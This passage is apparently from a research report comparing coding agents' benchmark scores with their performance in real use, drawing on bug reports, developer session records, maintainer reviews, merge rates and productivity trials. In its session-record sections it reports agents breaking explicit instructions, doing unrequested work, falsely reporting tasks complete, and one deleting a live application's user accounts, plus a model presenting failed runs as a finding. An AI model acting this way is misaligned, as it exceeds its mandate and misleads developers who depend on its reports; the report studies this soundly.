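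This seems to conflict with SWE-INTERACT, where revealing requirements gradually lowered the two best models' scores by more than 20 points. The models, tasks and conversations all differed. SWE-INTERACT's user started out vague, while each part of a split request was clear enough to act on by itself. A likely explanation is that agents cope well with several clear instructions in a row but badly when they have to find out what the user wants. In either case, a company that caps spending per task can't assume that a solve rate measured on single requests will hold, because longer conversations will reach the cap sooner.

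### Public and private codebases

Most companies' code is private, and most benchmark code is public. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, which allows a comparison between the two. It has 731 tasks from 11 public repositories and 276 from 18 private codebases obtained from startups. They wrote the requests and set up the containers the same way for both sets, so the sets are much more alike than Harvest and SWE-bench are.

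The table compares scores from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026 with those from the public one. It includes the four models that ran in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, on both sets.

| Model | Public code | Private code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 |
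| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 |

All four models scored lower on private code. The private scores are uncertain by about six points either way, so Claude Opus 4.6's drop could be due to chance, but the other three drops are too large for that. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on public code and trailed it by 3.7 on private code, a gap too small to establish that Opus is better there. The evidence that GPT-5.4's lead shrank is somewhat stronger, and it is consistent with Harvest, where the two models scored about the same.

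The much larger drops for older models seem to come partly from different run limits. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on the public leaderboard and 9.1% on the private one, but its public runs allowed up to 250 turns with no cost limit, while its private score apparently comes from an earlier round with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues also report a public score of 17.6% under those tighter limits, which reduces the drop from 33.6 points to 8.5. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort similarly falls from 25.9% to 15.7%.

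Privacy could explain the remaining drop of roughly ten points, but so could other differences between the repositories. Models may have seen the public ones in training, although Deng and colleagues chose repositories whose licences discourage this. The startups' code may also be harder to understand or have worse documentation. The choice of repositories may matter too, because some models solved more than half of the tasks in one public repository and under 10% in another. With only 11 repositories in one set and 18 in the other, a few unusually hard ones could produce much of the difference.

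Scale could test this last explanation with a third set of 858 tasks from 12 other public repositories. It keeps these tasks secret and doesn't publish results for them. If models did as badly on them as on the startups' code, the likely cause of the gap would be that models are familiar with the 11 published repositories or that easy repositories were selected. If models did as well on them as on the published tasks, the startups' code itself would be harder for them.

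Faulty tasks also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. In one, the request shows one space before a symbol but the hidden test requires two. If broken tasks are more common in the private set than in the public one, some of the drop comes from grading. If they are less common, the true drop is larger than the table shows.

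The four models in the table are also no longer the strongest. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and two other models above 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired public set. It listed no scores for a repaired private set, so a company can't tell from these leaderboards whether the newest models now do as well on private code as on public code.

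## Bug reports and session records from deployed agents

Harvest leaves out every request that never led to an accepted change. Bug reports and developers' session records cover many of those requests, along with crashes, login problems and disagreements about what the developer wanted. These sources are good evidence of which kinds of failure occur in use, but much weaker evidence of how often they occur, because the agents did not work on a common set of tasks.

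### Bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, studied bugs that users reported in three command-line agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three take bug reports on GitHub. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They downloaded every issue labelled as a bug that the projects had closed by 12 December 2025, or 6,051 in total. They wanted closed issues because these usually contain enough discussion to show what went wrong.
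2. Two of them read each issue and removed duplicates, tests, reports about obsolete versions, and reports they put down to the user's own mistake or configuration. This left 3,864.
3. Three of them sorted 600 reports, 200 per agent, into categories that they developed as they read, then applied the categories to the rest. Each report got one label for the type of bug, one for its root cause, one for its symptom and one for the part of the agent affected.

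They didn't reproduce the bugs, so the labels depend on what users and maintainers wrote.

Functional bugs, where a feature doesn't work, made up 67.0% of the reports. In one, Codex displayed a patch instead of applying it. Usability and interface bugs made up 17.9%, compatibility bugs 7.6%, performance bugs 5.9% and security bugs 1.7%. A compatibility bug affects only some environments. For example, Claude Code failed on an Ubuntu machine with an unsupported version of Node.js.

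The 7.6% leaves out many problems that a developer would blame on the environment, because a bug can count as functional and still have an environmental cause. The labels for root causes and symptoms show more of them. (A development container is a container set up for everyday programming.)

| Problem | Kind of label | Reports | Share of 3,864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system or platform restrictions | Root cause | 154 | 4.0% |
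| Wrong paths or directories | Root cause | 132 | 3.4% |
| Missing or wrong environment variables | Root cause | 127 | 3.3% |
| Incompatible shell | Root cause | 118 | 3.1% |
| Network, proxy or VPN | Root cause | 103 | 2.7% |
| Insufficient permissions | Root cause | 85 | 2.2% |
| Shell or terminal fault while running a command | Symptom | 106 | 2.7% |
| Setup fails on one platform | Symptom | 42 | 1.1% |
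| Setup fails for lack of permissions | Symptom | 34 | 0.9% |
| Failure in a development container or Windows Subsystem for Linux | Symptom | 28 | 0.7% |
| Proxy, VPN or other network trouble | Symptom | 25 | 0.6% |

Every report has a root cause and a symptom, so the two groups of rows overlap. Networks and proxies account for 103 root causes but only 25 symptoms, presumably because a developer behind a proxy usually sees only a timeout or a connection error.

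The share of bug reports attributed to the environment depends on which problems count as environmental. Zhang and colleagues place 404 reports (10.5%) in their root-cause category for environments and platforms. Adding reports about paths, environment variables, installation, networks, permissions, security restrictions and text encoding brings the total to 1,054 (27%).

Only 10.0% of the reports had a root cause in the model's own behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the bugs come from the engineering around the model. That describes the reports fairly, but the researchers acknowledge that developers tend to report failures that block their work and put up with mediocre code. The researchers also didn't usually count an occasional wrong answer as a bug. The 10% is therefore a poor measure of how often the model gives developers poor results.

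### Why these shares are not failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and nobody outside the three companies knows how many times developers used these agents. The number of reports in the study depends on several unknown quantities:

```
reports studied = uses × P(failure) × P(reported | failure) × P(kept in the study | reported)
```

Suppose developers run an agent 900,000 times on macOS and Linux, where 1% of sessions hit an environment bug, and 100,000 times on Windows, where 5% do. That makes 9,000 failures on macOS and Linux and 5,000 on Windows. If developers report one failure in 100, the tracker receives 90 reports from macOS and Linux and 50 from Windows. Windows accounts for a minority of the reports even though its failure rate is five times as high. If Windows users tend to give up and report only one failure in 500, they send 10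 reports.

Removing duplicates takes away another clue. A bug that stopped 10,000 developers counts once, and so does a bug that stopped one.

Comparing the agents' shares has the same problem. Compatibility bugs make up 9.8% of the Codex reports and 6.3% of the Claude Code reports. Codex may work less well across platforms, or Claude Code may have had more bugs of other kinds.

The study covers only closed reports, so it could also undercount problems caused by developers' environments. If maintainers can't reproduce a bug because it occurs only behind one company's proxy, they may leave the report open for months. The reports are at least a year old, and all three agents have changed since.

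Removing reports of users' configuration errors may hide even more failures. Suppose an agent fails on a company laptop because the developer never told it about the company's certificate. A maintainer could reasonably call that a configuration error and close the report. It is still a failure of transfer, because an agent that scored well in a container did nothing useful on the laptop. Zhang and colleagues removed 2,187 of the 6,051 closed reports but don't say how many they removed for each reason, so the number of such failures they excluded is unknown.

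The shares can't serve as weights in the transport formula either, because they measure how many complaints mention a proxy, while the weights must measure how much of a company's work takes place behind one. Experiments with injected faults could supply an agent's success rate behind a proxy, but the company would still have to measure how much of its own work is done that way.

The reports are more useful for deciding what to test. More than a hundred separate reports of incompatible shells show that the problem takes many forms. A benchmark that runs only in Bash on Linux would probably miss most of those forms. The agents' vendors could turn such counts into rates by publishing, for each operating system, the number of sessions and how many ended in each kind of error.

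### Developers' corrections in 20,574 sessions

Session records also include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they allow a rough estimate of how often agents fail. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combined 14,789 sessions that developers had exported to public repositories using SpecStory with 5,785 sessions from the first release of *SWE-chat*. Developers used an agent inside a code editor in about 12,200 of these sessions and a command-line agent, mostly Claude Code, in the other 8,300 or so.

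The study looked for "misalignment", which it defines as a breakdown between the developer and the agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. It found these episodes in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed possible episodes, with quotations from the conversation as evidence.
2. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked whether the quotations supported each claim. It kept 16,118 of 29,896. The most common fault was a claim that the agent had failed to do something it might have done outside the recorded chat.
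3. GPT-5.4 labelled each remaining episode by symptom, cause, damage and resolution.

Two experts checked 200 of the final episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The labels are less reliable, matching the experts' labels 84% of the time for symptoms, 72% for causes and 64% for the severity of the damage.

An episode can have more than one symptom, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line |
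|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed or unsuitable command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

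Faulty code, which most benchmarks measure, ranks only fourth. In one episode, a developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling. In another, the agent said all ten parts of a task were complete, but the developer then hit an error because a database column didn't exist.

Failure patterns also differed between editor and command-line agents. Faulty code was nearly three times as common in the editor episodes. The gap shrinks to about two to one within the SpecStory data, so part of it comes from mixing two collections. Developers may also choose different tasks for each kind of agent. Even so, when a company moves from an editor agent to a command-line agent, its old list of common failures may no longer apply.

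In about 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. The second figure is rough because severity was the least reliable label. When the labeling was rerun with Claude Opus 4.8, its labels differed from GPT-5.4's mainly on where wasted effort ends and damage begins.

Eleven episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those affected systems outside the project. In one, the agent made a cloud configuration change that deleted an application's user accounts, and its next change would have deleted them again. This harm could not occur in an isolated benchmark container, because it has no real users.

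Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended only after the developer pushed back. The study takes this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. That may be true, but the percentage is weak evidence because the method counts an episode only if the developer objects. It leaves out mistakes that an agent notices and fixes before anyone complains.

### How often developers object

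*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classified 74,998 messages that developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 11,579 sessions. This study and the other two give very different impressions of how often agents fail.

| Source | What it counts | Rate per developer message |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat*, Claude Code sessions | Messages that correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure | 45.7% |
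| Tang and colleagues | Messages that report something broken | 24.0% |
| Tang and colleagues | Messages that redirect output that runs but isn't what the developer wanted | 7.2% |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, editor | Episodes of misalignment | 13.2% |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, command line | Episodes of misalignment | 5.1% |

The highest rate is nine times the lowest, although both are for command-line agents, mainly Claude Code. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. SWE-chat counts every message that pushes back, including those in which developers change their minds halfway through a task. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts a string of complaints about one problem as a single episode and excludes complaints that lack clear evidence. When judging whether a message contained any pushback, SWE-chat's classifier also agreed with human judges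 on only 79 of 100 messages.

Tang and colleagues' 24.0% includes reports of bugs that the agent didn't cause. A developer who pastes an error log may be starting an ordinary bug fix. The 3.8% of messages that report that an earlier fix didn't work are clearer evidence. Their share was 4.2% in sessions with at least four messages and 1.1% in shorter ones.

The three studies aren't independent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* used the early SWE-chat data and a later download of the SpecStory exports that Tang and colleagues had studied. Several researchers worked on both SpecStory studies. All the sessions come from developers who publish their conversations with agents. Two-thirds of Tang and colleagues' repositories had a single contributor, and about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company whose tool records them. A company with private code and locked-down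 laptops would find few cases like its own in these records.

### How much of the agent's code developers keep

SWE-chat links sessions to commits, so it can also measure how much of the agents' code developers keep. In the September 2026 release, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into a commit. Developers deleted 29.8%, and the agent or the developer overwrote the rest.

The figure in the April release was 44.3%. Agents may have improved in between, but part of the increase could come from a change in who was using which agent. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

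Whether developers keep an agent's code is an imperfect measure of its quality, because they may delete a temporary script that helped track down a bug or keep code that contains a vulnerability. When agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of the agents' lines, but a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.12 when developers wrote all the code. Developers won't complain about vulnerabilities they don't notice, and a benchmark's hidden tests would usually miss them too.

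Failed sessions are also more likely to be missing, because the session log never reaches the public repository if a developer abandons everything the agent did. The 59.4% also excludes sessions in which developers wrote all the committed code, and in some of those the agent may have written code that the developer threw away.

The researchers estimated how much abandoned sessions could affect another measure, a language model's rating of each session's success. The ratings averaged 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions had gone unrecorded and deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6. Neither the ratings nor the share of surviving lines can therefore be treated as the rate at which agents solve tasks in real use.

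### Which failures also appear on benchmarks

Environment problems look rare both on benchmarks and in session records, but for different reasons. *SWE-Next* (2026), which builds coding tasks with prepared environments, attributes 2.4% of its failed runs to the environment or the harness and 75.7% to poor patches. The first figure is low because the preparation worked. In the session records, malformed or unsuitable commands appear in 2.9% of episodes. The shell usually reports these errors at once, so the agent can often fix them before the developer has a reason to complain.

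Unsuitable commands are also concentrated in certain projects, which the 2.9% average doesn't show. When two consecutive sessions in a repository both contained misalignment, an unsuitable command in the second was about four times as likely as usual if the first had one. No other symptom persisted as strongly. We would expect this pattern if the cause is something that stays on the developer's machine, such as an unusual shell. The average is much too low for developers with such a machine.

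Benchmark studies also discard many of the kinds of failure that are common in bug trackers. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs of seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench. Of 5,040 possible runs, 1,197 (24%) ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of the infrastructure or the harness. The researchers excluded these runs because they wanted to study the agents' behaviour. As a result, crashes can look like a problem of real use simply because researchers have removed them from the benchmark data.

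The table shows where each kind of failure is likely to be visible.

| Failure | Benchmark runs | Session records | Bug reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Yes, through tests | If the developer objects | Seldom |
| Wrong diagnosis | Yes, from the agent's steps | If the developer objects | Seldom |
| Editing the wrong file | Yes, by comparison with the reference solution | If the developer notices | Sometimes |
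| Broken instructions, unrequested work | Only if the grading covers them | Yes | Sometimes |
| Misread request | Mainly with vague requests or a simulated user | Yes | Seldom |
| False report of success | If someone compares the report with the result | Yes | Sometimes |
| Harness crash | Often discarded | Partly | Yes |
| Login, billing or lost sessions | No, or discarded | Seldom | Yes |
| Damage to live systems | No | Yes, but rare | Sometimes |

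Some failures appear almost only in real use because benchmark tasks generally don't involve a user who logs in, returns to an earlier session or types at a keyboard. Of the bug reports, 258 described login or access problems, and 224 described failures to save or resume a session. Another 40 concerned typing, often in languages such as Chinese that need special input software.

Faulty code and wrong diagnoses appear in both benchmark runs and session records. In half of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent had made its decisive error by the seventh step, but no visible sign of failure appeared until around the sixteenth. In most of these errors, the agent acted on a mistaken belief. Misdiagnoses in the session records look similar, and 41% of them happened because the agent acted before it had gathered enough information. False reports of success appear in the session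 records and also in ResearchEnvBench, where agents made them when setting up research projects.

Other failures seem to differ between sources because each source can record different information. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that when a Mistral model had only Bash, the share of its failures that began with not finding the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. The researchers could measure this because they knew which files the reference solution changed. A session record has no reference solution, so the same mistake may look like faulty code or a misread request.

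Agents' failure to follow instructions seems specific to real use mainly because most benchmarks give the agent a single request. When Raghavendra and colleagues added a simulated user to benchmark tasks, forgotten requirements were among the most common problems, and misinterpretations made up about 14%. A benchmark can therefore reproduce some of the most common complaints from real sessions if it includes a conversation.

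Improvement on benchmarks may not reduce all of these failures equally. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while the share involving faulty code shrank and the share involving broken instructions grew. The growth in the share of broken instructions was statistically clear in both editor and command-line sessions, but the drop in the share of faulty code was clear only in editor sessions. Broken instructions may have become a larger share only because they declined more slowly than other problems. The pattern is consistent with agents having improved most at what tests can grade, but developers also changed their models and ways of working over the same months.

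## Maintainer reviews and trials with working developers

Many of the complaints in session records concern things that tests don't check, so an agent's solve rate may differ from the share of its work that people accept. Accepted work also may not save anyone time. Researchers have studied acceptance by asking maintainers to judge agents' patches and by counting merged pull requests. To study time savings, they have timed developers with and without AI.

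### Passing tests, being accepted and saving time

Suppose an agent fixes a leap-day bug in a date library. Its patch passes every test, but a maintainer rejects it because the agent wrote its own leap-year check when the library already had one. The maintainer replaces that check with the existing function in ten minutes. Writing the whole fix would have taken an hour, so the rejected patch still saved time.

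A simple formula connects acceptance with time. Let T be the time a developer needs to do a task alone, h the time spent writing the request and reviewing the result, and p the share of patches the developer accepts. If the developer throws away rejected patches and starts again, the average task takes h + (1 − p) × T with the agent. Subtracting that from T gives:

```
time saved per task = p × T − h
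```

Suppose agent H writes short patches that take ten minutes to handle, and developers accept 60% of them. Agent J writes long ones that take 25 minutes, and developers accept 70%. On one-hour tasks, H saves 26 minutes on average and J saves 17, so H is more useful despite its lower acceptance rate. If developers accept only 25% of an agent's patches, the agent wastes time on one-hour tasks when handling a patch takes more than 15 minutes. The formula leaves out some savings, because developers often repair a rejected patch or do other work while the agent runs.

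### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. The main analysis counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

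Reviewers don't always agree, even about good code. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

This adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that only about 41% of the patches were good:

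```
good × 68% + (1 − good) × 10% = 34%
good = 24 / 58 = 41%
```

The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%. An adjusted score of 50% could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63%, and METR's published intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

After the adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

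Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready. Even when METR counted every patch rated more than 80% ready as a success, the models' scores were about half of their test scores, so strictness about final details doesn't fully explain the gap.

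The ranking of models may change too. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
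| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but ties for last by maintainers' decisions. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Claude models. The estimates behind these rankings are rough, and METR considers only the large overall gap reliable.

The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The review was lenient in some ways, because METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests. All five models are more than a year old, so the share that maintainers would reject today could be quite different.

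The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that person's standards might explain the wider gap there. A company with strict reviewers could see a much larger drop than one with lenient reviewers, even with identical computers.

### Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests

GitHub records maintainers' real decisions on far more patches than four people could review. *AIDev* (2026), a dataset that many studies use, has 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 repositories. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 7,156 of these pull requests, written by Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

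| Type of task | Acceptance rate, all agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 82.1% | Claude Code, 92.3% |
| New features | 66.1% | Claude Code, 72.6% |
| Bug fixes | Not given | Cursor, 80.4% |

Codex had high acceptance rates across all nine types of task, from 59.6% to 88.6%, but no agent was best at every type. The 16-point gap between documentation and new features was larger than the usual gap between agents.

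An agent's overall acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask it to do. Suppose two agents both have an acceptance rate of 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for features. If documentation makes up 80% of one agent's work and 20% of the other's, and features make up the rest, their overall rates are 78.9% and 69.3%, even though they do equally well on each type of task.

Comparing agents within one type of task removes this problem but not the others. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex had an acceptance rate above 80% for new features, but in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, the highest rate for features was Claude Code's 72.6%. The two papers appeared in the same month, so the discrepancy is more likely due to different samples or definitions of a feature than to changes in the agents.

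Acceptance depends partly on the repository, because maintainers of popular projects tend to be stricter. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research showing that agents' pull requests are less likely to succeed in more popular repositories. Many pull requests are never reviewed by a second person. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests by users of Claude Code. The users had merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. In another of Hua's samples, 94.5% of pull requests were merged within a week, whereas *A Task-Level Evaluation* gives Claude an average acceptance rate of 66%. Both rates can be correct, because merging code into a personal project is a different decision from judging a stranger's contribution.

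Users also choose which model to use for each job. Hua found that, in one week of pull requests, those naming Claude Opus 4.8 were merged more often than those naming Claude Fable 5, by 2.6 percentage points, although Fable 5 scores higher on benchmarks. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

Products may differ in when they open a pull request. If one agent opens it before the developer has seen the code and another waits for the developer's approval, the second agent's worst patches never enter the data. For all these reasons, a company shouldn't use public acceptance rates to rank agents.

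### What happened when Claude Fable 5 disappeared

Between 12 June and 1 July 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5. Its users had to switch models, mostly to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua used the suspension to test whether the higher-scoring model had been better at helping them get code merged.

The study followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in the three days between its release and the suspension. The share of their Claude Code pull requests naming Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, then recovered to 27%. Hua compared the change in these developers' merge rate with the change for 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday.

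The merge rate was 1.4 points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined 1,208 developers who switched models at one of five upgrades, each of which raised the SWE-bench Pro score by 5 to 18 points. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across these upgrades and a sixth, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%).

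The results are good evidence that a ten-point benchmark gain doesn't produce a ten-point gain in merge rates, but they don't show that Fable 5 was no better. Before its release, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the rate could rise by only about seven points. A gain of 4.3 points, which is within the interval, would cut the share not merged within a week by more than half. A 10% increase in weekly output is also within the interval for that measure.

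Hua thinks the most likely explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that older models can already do. If so, a stronger model could solve many more hard benchmark tasks without changing what happens to ordinary pull requests. The stronger model might still have saved developers time on each pull request, but merge records don't show how long developers spent writing requests or correcting code.

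### METR's trials of time saved

In a randomized trial between February and June 2025, METR measured how long developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects listed 246 tasks they intended to do, which usually took an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, mainly the code editor Cursor, although the developers had expected to be faster.

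At that time, the best models solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would have merged only half of those patches, the models produced acceptable patches for 20–26% of the tasks. An experienced developer who knows a project well also needs little time to do a task without AI, so handling the AI's work can easily take more time than it saves. METR says the maintainer review makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. However, the trial's AI tools are now very old, and its result doesn't apply to current agents.

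A follow-up began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows the estimates METR (2026) published in February.

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

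METR considers the newer estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

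A trial can miss most of an agent's benefit if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. An agent would save four hours on each of three tasks and 15 minutes on each of the other seven, for a total saving of 27.5%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it has no reliable estimate of how much. Respondents to its May survey (METR, 2026) reported a median speed-up of three times and a smaller increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in 2025.

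To avoid the problem of missing tasks, METR gave every participant in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) the same job, which was to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of their own time to use. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

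This large difference between models doesn't necessarily contradict Hua's results. A script can almost always be made a little faster, so a stronger model has room to help, whereas most pull requests in Hua's data would have merged anyway. The pilot also covers only one task and compares two models rather than work with and without AI. The pilot is probably the more relevant study for a company choosing a model for difficult optimisation work.

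### Rollouts in companies

Most randomized trials at companies tested earlier AI assistants. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found a 26% increase in completed tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Two newer studies cover agents, but neither randomized who used them.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The study followed engineers who started using either tool in one week of January 2026. It used 15 months of earlier data, and colleagues who never used the tools, to predict how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without them. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (14.5% to 33.7%).

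People who adopt a tool early may differ from those who don't, for example because they are about to start a busy project. To check for this, the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which is reassuring. The engineers already had other versions of Copilot, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent.

Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in their own weeks without it. For Claude Code, the increase was 11.4%. The comparison between the two tools is weaker because Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals. Differences between the users and their projects may explain the gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

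Pull requests can increase faster than finished work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, or not at all. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, close to Microsoft's figure. But the number of completed work items in the firms' planning systems didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items don't seem to have become larger either.

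Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the code needed revision. In the formula above, h includes only the developer's own time. If a colleague spends 20 extra minutes reviewing each patch, the developer may report a saving that the company doesn't get. An agent that writes code that is easy to review could therefore be worth more to a company than one with a higher solve rate.

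### Current models on Epoch AI's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work. All six fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In an October round with slightly older models, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

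The October test is only weak evidence about coding agents. Its 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. Also, a result that meets 65% of the requirements may still save an employee several hours.

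### Separating the environment from review and workflow

None of these studies varied the environment while keeping everything else the same.

| Comparison | What changed | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer review | Maintainers judged the patches instead of tests | Grading |
| Acceptance rates by agent | Agents, users, tasks and repositories | A mixture that nobody has separated |
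| Fable 5's suspension | The model developers could use | The model, including its speed and usage limits |
| METR's 2025 trial | Whether developers could use AI | How AI fitted into their work |
| Chen and Stratton's firms | Whether the firm had adopted agents | Adoption, with review limiting the gains |

The developers in the last three rows worked in their own environments, so the results include any slowdown of the agents caused by company proxies or broken installations, but they don't show how large it was.

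The codebase is a partial exception, because it is part of the environment and also affects review. Farrag analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% pointed to existing code outside the proposed change, as the date library's maintainer did with the leap-year function. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so both humans and agents seem to need more background knowledge to work in large codebases. A benchmark of small repositories would probably understate how often reviewers make such comments.

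A company that compares a leaderboard score with its own merge rate might attribute the difference to its developers' laptops when the main cause is its reviewers.

It can separate the causes by measuring the steps in between. Suppose an agent solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks, but the company's reviewers would merge only 40% of its patches for a sample of the company's own past tasks. The company could run the project's hidden tests on those patches, then have the agent repeat the same tasks in a clean container:

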